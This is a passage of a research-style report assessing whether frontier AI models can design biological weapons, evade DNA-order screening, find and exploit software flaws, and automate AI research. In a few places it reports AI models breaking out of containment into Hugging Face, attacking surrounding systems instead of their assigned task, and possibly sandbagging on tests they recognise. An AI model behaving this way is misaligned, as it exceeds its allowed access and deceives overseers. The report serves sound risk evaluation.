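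Binding means that a protein attaches to its target. Many medicines work by binding, and a protein that binds may also have no effect at all. The result doesn't show that a protein would harm a person, survive in the body or reach the place where it could act. If a design needed three independent properties and had an 11% chance of each, only about one in 750 would have all three. Real properties are seldom independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why success at one step is weak evidence that a design would work as a weapon.

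Specialised models also helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates in OpenAI's work. General-purpose models can be poor at choosing candidates on their own. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on a test, since retired by OpenAI, that asked it to identify the only one of five similar proteins that actually binds. Other software had confidently predicted that all five would.

An agent that can use specialised tools may not need that skill itself, and it may also be able to build the tools. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to recreate published biological AI models from the papers that described them. Without safeguards, its versions achieved 78% to 107% of the original performance, depending on the task. This ability probably matters more for design than a slightly higher score on a virology exam, because it lets an agent obtain capabilities that its developer never trained into it.

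### Comparisons with expert designers

The most direct comparison uses a test involving RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The company Dyno Therapeutics has given the test to 57 people, whom Anthropic describes as coming from the leading edge of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. They receive a set of RNA sequences with experimental scores, without knowing what the scores measure. In two to three hours, they have to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as highly as possible.

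Claude Mythos 5.1 attempted the task eight times. Its typical result was above the 75th percentile of the human participants for design and above the 90th for prediction, and one attempt beat the best person at prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in that labour market. That is a little generous, because taking the best of eight attempts gives the model an advantage the humans did not have. Still, a general-purpose model is now clearly better than the typical expert at a short, well-defined design problem.

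The results are weaker on harder problems. OpenAI uses four tests with unpublished experimental data as proxies for its Critical threshold, and GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four.

| What the model had to predict | GPT-6 Astra's best score | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
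| How well certain animal viruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear next in an evolving bacteriophage system (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI set these thresholds through internal discussion and outside advice, including a survey of 14 experts for three of the tests, and regards them as preliminary. They are not based on experts' scores, so a model could miss all four and still beat every human who tried the tests. The models' scores mainly suggest that they cannot yet predict the behavior of living systems well enough to replace much laboratory work.

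Experts have been fairly consistent about where models lag behind them. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it rarely came up with new ideas and kept returning to the same design whatever they asked. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the model tended to over-engineer and had difficulty telling workable plans from unworkable ones. OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to look for new threats using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

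Two scientists are a very small sample, and they used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge. A skilled team asking precise questions might get more out of the same model. Still, by late 2026 general-purpose models had clearly surpassed typical specialists at answering written questions, but there was no good public evidence that they had surpassed the best designers. OpenAI has begun to measure design ability more directly with EUREKA-Bench, a new exploratory test in which models must invent methods for prediction problems in biology. Each method's novelty is graded separately from its performance.

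### Screening DNA orders

Someone with a biological design on a computer usually has to order the DNA from a company. Many of these companies compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous proteins and pathogens. AI could undermine that check by redesigning a known protein so that it keeps its function but has an unfamiliar sequence.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, 2025), a Microsoft-led team used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four biosecurity screening programs. Many went undetected. The team alerted the software's developers before publishing, and after updates the programs caught on average 97% of the variants judged most likely to still work.

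The team made none of the proteins, so "most likely to still work" is a prediction, based largely on whether a variant should fold into the same shape. Some of the 3% that the software missed might be harmless, and some variants judged unlikely to work might be harmful. The study is much stronger evidence of a weakness in the screening software than of new weapons. It also shows that defenders could fix most of the problem within months.

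Anthropic has similar doubts about a SecureBio test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening and still assembles as intended. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. The automatic grading could pass designs that would not work and reject some that would, so Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

### Who grades the tests

Most of the evidence on plans and new designs comes from the companies that sell the models. They choose the tests, recruit many of the graders and decide what counts as crossing a threshold. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced a revised threshold for novel weapons. The revision may be justified, but it makes successive judgements harder to compare. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what kind of result would count as crossing it.

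The panels are also small. For chemical weapons, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card gives ratings from three experts. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0. Replacing one expert could have changed the overall impression. Companies also have conflicting incentives, because a frightening result can advertise a model's power, but crossing a threshold means costly safeguards and blocked customers.

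Outside evidence supports part of the companies' account. SecureBio's tests confirm AI's lead over virologists, and the AI Security Institute found that AI substantially helps novices with written plans. Neither result shows whether AI can outdo a leading weapons designer, so the public has to rely mainly on company panels for that.

The tests could also understate the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that models may recognise tests and deliberately underperform, and Anthropic noticed that even its version without safety training sometimes refused or did worse on a small share of dangerous tasks. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those programmes already have specialists who can catch a model's mistakes and laboratories where they can test its suggestions,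 so a model that saves these specialists time could be dangerous well before it surpasses them.

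## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Offensive software is the one class of weapon that an AI agent can design, test and use entirely on computers. It requires no laboratory or materials, which are the main obstacles to most other weapons. Testers can let a model attack a simulated company network, so they don't need harmless substitutes either. The skill also bears directly on loss of control, because the barriers that keep an agent where its developer put it are mostly software. OpenAI's agents got through some of these barriers when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

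### The stages of an attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could misuse. For example, a program might set aside memory for a name of up to 100 characters but never check how long the name is. A vulnerability that the software's developer doesn't know about yet is called a zero-day.

1. The attacker finds the flaw by reading the code or by trying strange inputs.
2. An input that makes the program crash proves that the flaw is real.
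3. The attacker turns the crash into an exploit, an input that makes the program do something useful to the attacker, such as run their commands.
4. Modern software often confines risky code to a sealed-off area called a sandbox, so the attacker may have to chain several flaws together to get out and gain an administrator's powers.
5. From the first machine, the attacker moves through the network to the data or controls they want, preferably without anyone noticing.

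Many tests of AI cover only part of this sequence. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* ranks outcomes from triggering a known flaw up to achieving an attacker's real goal, such as stealing data. A complete operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities.

The early stages of an attack suit AI because feedback is fast and automatic. An agent can detect whether a program crashed, so it can try thousands of variations without a person to judge them, much as Lean let agents correct a proof step by step. An intruder trying to stay hidden gets no such feedback when a security team starts watching.

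### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and security companies, because it feared that others could misuse the model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for such dangers, said the model had the skills of an advanced security researcher, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The release programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the companies fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

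The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. It got to the end in three of its ten runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. But these networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

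Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation skill, on which Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimated lead was about seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

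The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious vulnerabilities as their 2025 baseline. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The best test was curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one was real, and it was minor. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, nevertheless considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Mozilla's view could be consistent with the curl result if earlier tools had left few flaws in curl to find.

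Epoch AI concluded that the practical benefit was probably in sorting real flaws from false alarms. A model that can build a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people a great deal of time.

Progress was already fast before this model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long after seven months.

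### A network with no planted weakness

AISI then spent five months building a harder target, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and software that detects attacks on individual machines. Unlike "The Last Ones", it contained no deliberate way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without hints.

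On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since one with a 78% success rate would manage that about one time in twenty. More strikingly, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

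GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). That is about $11 an hour, far less than a security specialist would charge. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company network. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, responded to its alerts. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards too, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with them.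 But specialists had designed this network to resist attack, and AISI's chief executive said they had expected it to hold for much longer.

### Real products and hardened targets

Simulated networks can contain mistakes that make an attack easier. Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids some of these mistakes by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. It gives the model a fixed goal and, according to *FrontierCyber*, checks objectively whether the model reached it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device.

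GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had rated Easy, 30% of those rated Medium, 39% of those rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. It also did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that Irregular's ratings, which are predictions of difficulty, are rough.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and chained them to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can, without human intervention, develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack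 on hardened targets from only a general goal. In the system card, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level. GPT-6.2 Astra later received the same rating, and according to Constantin, AISI said that its results supported both ratings.

The two sets of tests are hard to reconcile fully. Experts led OpenAI's assessments and may have guided the model, which succeeded against one browser and one operating system rather than "many" systems. Treating the model as Critical was a sensible precaution, but Irregular's results suggest that it could not yet reliably break into the best-protected targets.

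Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 29% and its successor, Mythos 5, 37%. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 likewise described only a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. On Irregular's separate tests of evading detection, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

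| Test | Result | Human comparison | Cost | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert challenges | Mythos Preview: 73% | Tasks that AISI rates as expert level | Up to 50 million tokens (pieces of text) per run | No active defenders |
| "The Last Ones" | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | An estimated 20 hours of human work | Up to 100 million tokens per run in the first test | No active defenders |
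| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | The specialists who designed the defences | Median of $168 | Automated protection, no security team |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 | Predicted difficulty, up to Elite | Lower per success than GPT-5.6 Sol at equal token prices | Real products, in at least one case with a protection switched off |

### Whether defenders gain as much

Anthropic argues that the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it invaluable for finding and fixing flaws, and that defenders can gain a lasting advantage. Good evidence supports the first claim. In two weeks, AISI staff used AI models to find several real problems in their own research platform, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities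 in one month this autumn, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Defenders can also search their code before release, when no attacker has access to it.

A fix protects people only once they install it. Publishing one also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old code with the new. A company that installs updates ten days after their release is safe if attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, but it is exposed for nine days if a model can write one in a day. AI's clearest improvement has been in exploiting known flaws, which makes this delay dangerous. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many hospitals and factories run equipment they can't update that quickly.

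Defenders also have to be more careful with AI. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. For example, a bank cares if an agent crashes a server by mistake, while a criminal may not.

Restricting access to the best models gives defenders some extra time, though probably not much. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that one such model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges. Costs are also falling. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a serious browser flaw that generally available models could not find in May, but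 found for $43 in July and about $4 in September. Xint sells security testing and studied only one flaw, so this rate of decline may not be typical.

Attacks took longer to increase than these results might suggest. In September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks using AI (Martin, 2026). These attacks all exploited familiar weaknesses, and the AI tools gave attackers speed and scale but no new abilities. Some may have replaced attacks that people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

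So far, AI seems to help defenders most where software has active developers and quick updates, and attackers most where organisations neglect basic security. AI developers can neglect it too. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. An agent may therefore escape its limits without expert hacking skills.

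An AI agent would also have to attempt an attack. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of runs, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran both models without their normal cyber safeguards. Astra's result is encouraging, although the model might have behaved well because it recognised the test.

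### Typical experts, the best experts and state teams

The evidence suggests that AI agents match typical experts, at least when nobody is actively defending the system. In June 2025, Claude entered a competition with about 180 teams from leading technology companies. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, then solved only two more in two days and finished 39th. Newer models don't stall so quickly. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful attempt at Zero Energy took more than 42 hours. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that in less than three weeks frontier models had done a year's worth of its penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

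AI agents could plausibly match the best experts at finding flaws and writing exploits, but the evidence is mixed. Mozilla's judgement and OpenAI's browser attack support this view, while the unsolved Elite challenges and Irregular's finding on hardened targets count against it. A direct contest would help settle the question, with leading researchers and a model given the same amount of time to attack the same unfamiliar software.

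No public evidence shows that AI models match state hacking teams, and no published test appears to compare the two. State teams can also do much that these tests leave out, such as recruiting an insider, tampering with equipment before delivery or staying hidden in a network for years. Models on the ranges were rewarded for breaking in and faced no security team that could detect and remove them. State teams can also use AI, so a model working alone would have to surpass experts who have similar models.

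## From a design to a working weapon

A hacking tool is finished once its code works. With other weapons, someone still has to obtain materials, build the weapon, test and correct it, produce enough of it and get it to a target. Better AI could help at every stage, but much more at some than at others.

| Stage | What intelligence can replace | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Knowing what a design needs | The materials themselves, and permission to buy controlled ones |
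| Fabrication | Instructions, machine settings and, with robots, some skilled handwork | Equipment, energy and space |
| Testing | Choosing tests and predicting some results | The physical result and the wait for it |
| Correction | Working out why a test failed | Another round of building and testing |
| Production | Planning and quality control | A larger plant and more material |
| Delivery | Planning and steering | A vehicle, and a way past defences |

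Testing and correction usually take several rounds, and in physical work, good judgement about what to try next can save more time than thinking faster. Suppose a laboratory project needs 20 rounds, each with 3 days of thinking and 11 days of building and testing, so it takes 280 days. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to 220 days. An AI that thought no faster than people, but chose its experiments so well that it needed only 10 rounds, would cut it to 140.

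### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions do not fully convey. Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, according to a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. A language model can learn explicit knowledge from text more easily than tacit knowledge.

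*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the classic study of tacit knowledge in weapons work. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they describe how physicists on the Manhattan Project at first expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

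In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American atomic bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Several British scientists had worked on the original, yet Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the American project and produced a significantly different bomb.

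Fuchs's description was probably better than anything a language model would give a stranger, so these cases are strong evidence that information alone is not enough. They don't show how much of the delay came from missing skills, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

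MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, whose programs for simulating nuclear explosions had up to a million lines of code. The designers insisted that using the programs still required human judgement. At the time, the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if these designers all died without training successors, a country that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it.

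Biological weapons depend even more on specialised knowledge, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, considers lack of access to this knowledge the greatest barrier to making them. A programme's success depends on how well its members create and share knowledge, which is particularly difficult in a covert programme because secrecy keeps colleagues from talking. A New Scientist review quoted in Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published* says failure was the main feature of the five largest programmes. The Soviet Union, the United States, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo all fell well short of their aims.

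*AI and Cheap Weapons* draws a different lesson from Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but failed because it understood its weapons poorly. The essay argues that a powerful AI could have supplied the missing expertise. That is plausible for any question the cult knew to ask. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in an earlier article also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that even programmes with the necessary information and expertise could fail, because success also depends on intangible factors such as how people work together. AI might help with some of this too, since a model remains available when staff leave and its copies can share information, but it can pass on only what somebody recorded or what it learned from results.

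Biologists at SecureBio think the term "tacit knowledge" covers too many different kinds of skill. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues, 2026), they estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a full procedure reliably in weeks or months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological harm require only the basic skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it.

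### The laboratory trial with novices

The best test of whether AI can make up for missing practical skills is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use the internet but not AI tools. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

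The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three stood in for the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). There was no statistically significant difference on any single task either. The clearest sign of a benefit was in keeping cells alive. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

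So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, at least for these models and users, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

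Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone work teaches things that text does not. But the models' advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the manual work seemed to be the difficult part.

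According to participants' notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate for the handwork was 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). If all 60 people who ordered materials had got the computer work right and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the lab. Still, bad advice accounts for a good part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

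The models in the trial are now well out of date. Participants mostly had systems such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. There seems to be no published trial of similar size with 2026 models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies, including two other laboratory trials, with 8 and 10 participants.

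AISI reports better results for novices, who succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help in its internal studies. Those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and performance in the cell task, the only one where they could test for it. AISI's finding is weaker evidence than the trial because AISI did not give success rates or results for a comparison group, and heavy users may have been more motivated.

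AI helps novices much more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. Even a similar gain in the laboratory might not raise the danger proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

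### Photographs, simulations and hired help

A model that can interpret images may be able to teach some of what text leaves out. In mid-2025, models outperformed experts for the first time on AISI's questions about photographs of laboratory problems, such as contamination. However, 40% of the AI group in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more did no better at keeping cells alive. Later models may be more helpful, but users still have to notice that something is worth photographing. Real results are also messier than published ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw data, partly because existing tests rely on images selected for scientific papers.

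Simulation can replace some physical tests where scientists understand the process well and have good data. Biology is harder to simulate. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to judge models' plans for assembling DNA, but notes that the simulator cannot capture every variation in materials, handling and growth. Better simulators would reduce the number of failed rounds of testing, though somebody would still have to run experiments to check their accuracy.

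An agent could also hire or persuade people who already have the skills. This is probably the quickest way to acquire tacit knowledge, but Britain still met many practical problems even though it had people who had worked on the original bomb. An agent could divide the work so that no helper recognised its purpose and reported it, but then no helper would know enough to warn it that the parts did not fit together. Secrecy causes much the same problem in covert state programmes.

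### Laboratories run by AI

Robots could do all the physical work that a novice would otherwise have to do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which software records what is known, chooses the next experiment and turns it into instructions for machines. The machines run the experiment, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. Language models reduce the amount of specialized software this requires, but they introduce a new risk, since a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce material.

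Google tested such a loop in 2026, with agents that designed molecules, planned experiments on a liquid-handling robot, read the results and adjusted the next round. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the software kept a continuously updated digital copy of the workbench and checked each command for problems such as collisions before sending it. In one search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, the system found what looked like better candidates, but control experiments showed that they did not recognise the target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Scientists still reviewed the designs, checked the plans and supervised the robot, and Google calls the system a research prototype.

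*ABC-Bench* (2026) had a model write instructions for a robot to assemble DNA. All three attempts worked, and sequencing confirmed the results. The first versions often contained errors in the robot's programming language, but the model consistently corrected them after seeing the error message once. Three is a small sample, since a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty. But the robot's work was similar to one of the tasks that most of Active Site's novices failed, and it didn't require anyone to have manual dexterity.

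Choosing experiments is harder for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and gave agents only the evidence available at the time. The agents chose the next step, and graders compared their choice with the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Both were better at interpreting earlier experiments than at choosing the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that agents often had the necessary knowledge.

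The laboratory's decision was not always the best one, so an agent with a better idea could lose points. Even so, the result suggests that today's agents would save more time by speeding up each round than by reducing the number of rounds. They could partly make up for this by running many experiments at once, if they had enough machines.

Automated laboratories also work best within narrow limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that they can automate parts of the experimental cycle with a fixed set of equipment, but that even a highly integrated laboratory may perform only a few physical operations. It also warns against accepting early successes uncritically. In January 2026, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for new materials, published a correction that revised their claims about how novel its materials were and how well the syntheses had worked.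 Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that run around the clock but still depend on people to fix problems.

An agent planning to make a weapon would need one of these laboratories. If it rented one, the owner could inspect its orders, and if it built one, it would have to buy specialised equipment and find people to install it.

### Nuclear weapons, conventional arms and drones

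Expertise is a smaller part of the problem for nuclear weapons. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that even free technical advice would not remove the physical cost of enriching uranium and of large-scale manufacturing. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs besides physicists, chemists and computing power: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage a large construction project and somewhere to test. AI might replace some of the scientists and make better use of the computers, but it would not provide the rest.

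Such projects are also hard to hide. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, South Africa's programme was relatively small and covert, but US intelligence could follow it in reasonable detail.

There is much less public evidence about AI designing nuclear or conventional weapons than there is for biology, and governments classify much of the relevant work. Anthropic's September tests, which also covered conventional weapons, found that models could do some specialised military and intelligence tasks. But a good answer to an engineering question is still several stages away from a weapon that works reliably. In conventional arms, better AI should help most with calculations, simulations and software, and least with special materials, precision manufacturing and live testing.

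Steering a drone and designing one are different tasks for AI. Steering means following a route, recognising a target or coordinating with other drones, which a small specialised program can do without being able to design an aircraft. *AI and Cheap Weapons* notes that many of the attack drones used in Ukraine relied on satellite positioning and human pilots, which made them vulnerable to jamming, and argues that autonomous navigation would remove that weakness. Successful autonomous navigation would show that AI can fly a drone well, but not that it can design a better drone than an engineer can.

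The distinction is less sharp for a general-purpose agent that writes the steering software, because that software is part of the weapon's design. Agents are already good at programming and could test much of the code in a simulator, so drones may be the conventional weapon that AI agents improve first. The aircraft itself still needs motors, batteries and flight tests. The essay also suggests that bumblebee-sized drones are feasible because bumblebees can fly and navigate. This shows that physics allows such a machine, but not that any human or AI knows how to build one.

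The number of weapons can matter more than clever design. According to the essay, Russia's drones once knocked out a third of Ukraine's electricity grid in a week, although only about 20% of them got through. An attack like that depends on factories and supplies, and a better design reduces the need for them only if it makes each drone cheaper or more likely to reach its target.

### Materials, time and detection

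Better AI weakens some barriers much more than others. Explicit knowledge is already a weak barrier, and mistakes in planning and troubleshooting are becoming a weaker one as models improve. Manual skill is likely to become less of a barrier too, wherever standard robots can do the work. Unwritten expert judgement should remain a barrier for longer, because a model needs results from real experiments to learn it, and weapons programmes rarely publish theirs.

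The need for materials is a strong barrier to nuclear weapons, because turning natural uranium into bomb fuel requires an industrial plant, however intelligent the designer is. It is a weaker barrier to biological weapons, for which *AI and Cheap Weapons* considers the physical costs small. Protection against biological weapons depends more on the skill needed to make them, on companies that screen orders and on the chance that somebody notices the attempt.

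AI can shorten a project by reducing the rounds of experiments needed or by running more experiments in parallel, but it cannot make cells grow on demand. Working in parallel also takes more equipment, material and people, each of which makes a secret project easier to detect. An agent hiding from its developer would have to trade speed against secrecy at every stage. A government with its own laboratories and factories would not have to hide from its own police and may already have the materials, so better AI could help it considerably sooner than it helps a lone novice or an agent acting without human support.

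## How much AI research AI systems now do

Nearly all AI research happens on computers. Its scarcest physical input is computing power, which the companies that train the leading models already have, so it has no equivalent of the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear weapon. If agents became better than people at this research, they would face few of the obstacles that slow down a weapons project.

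AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing AI. Partial automation is already well advanced at the leading laboratories, but agents have taken over some steps much faster than others.

### Who does each step

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to detect more of its own mistakes. Someone first has to decide that this deserves more attention than, say, making the model faster. Someone then has to propose a method, such as training the model on worked solutions that contain deliberate errors, and someone has to write the code that produces those solutions and trains a small model on them. The experiment may run for days and crash several times. When it finishes, someone has to judge whether the improvement is real or whether test questions leaked into the training data. Finally, someone has to decide whether to use the method in training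 the main model, where a mistake would waste a great deal of expensive computing.

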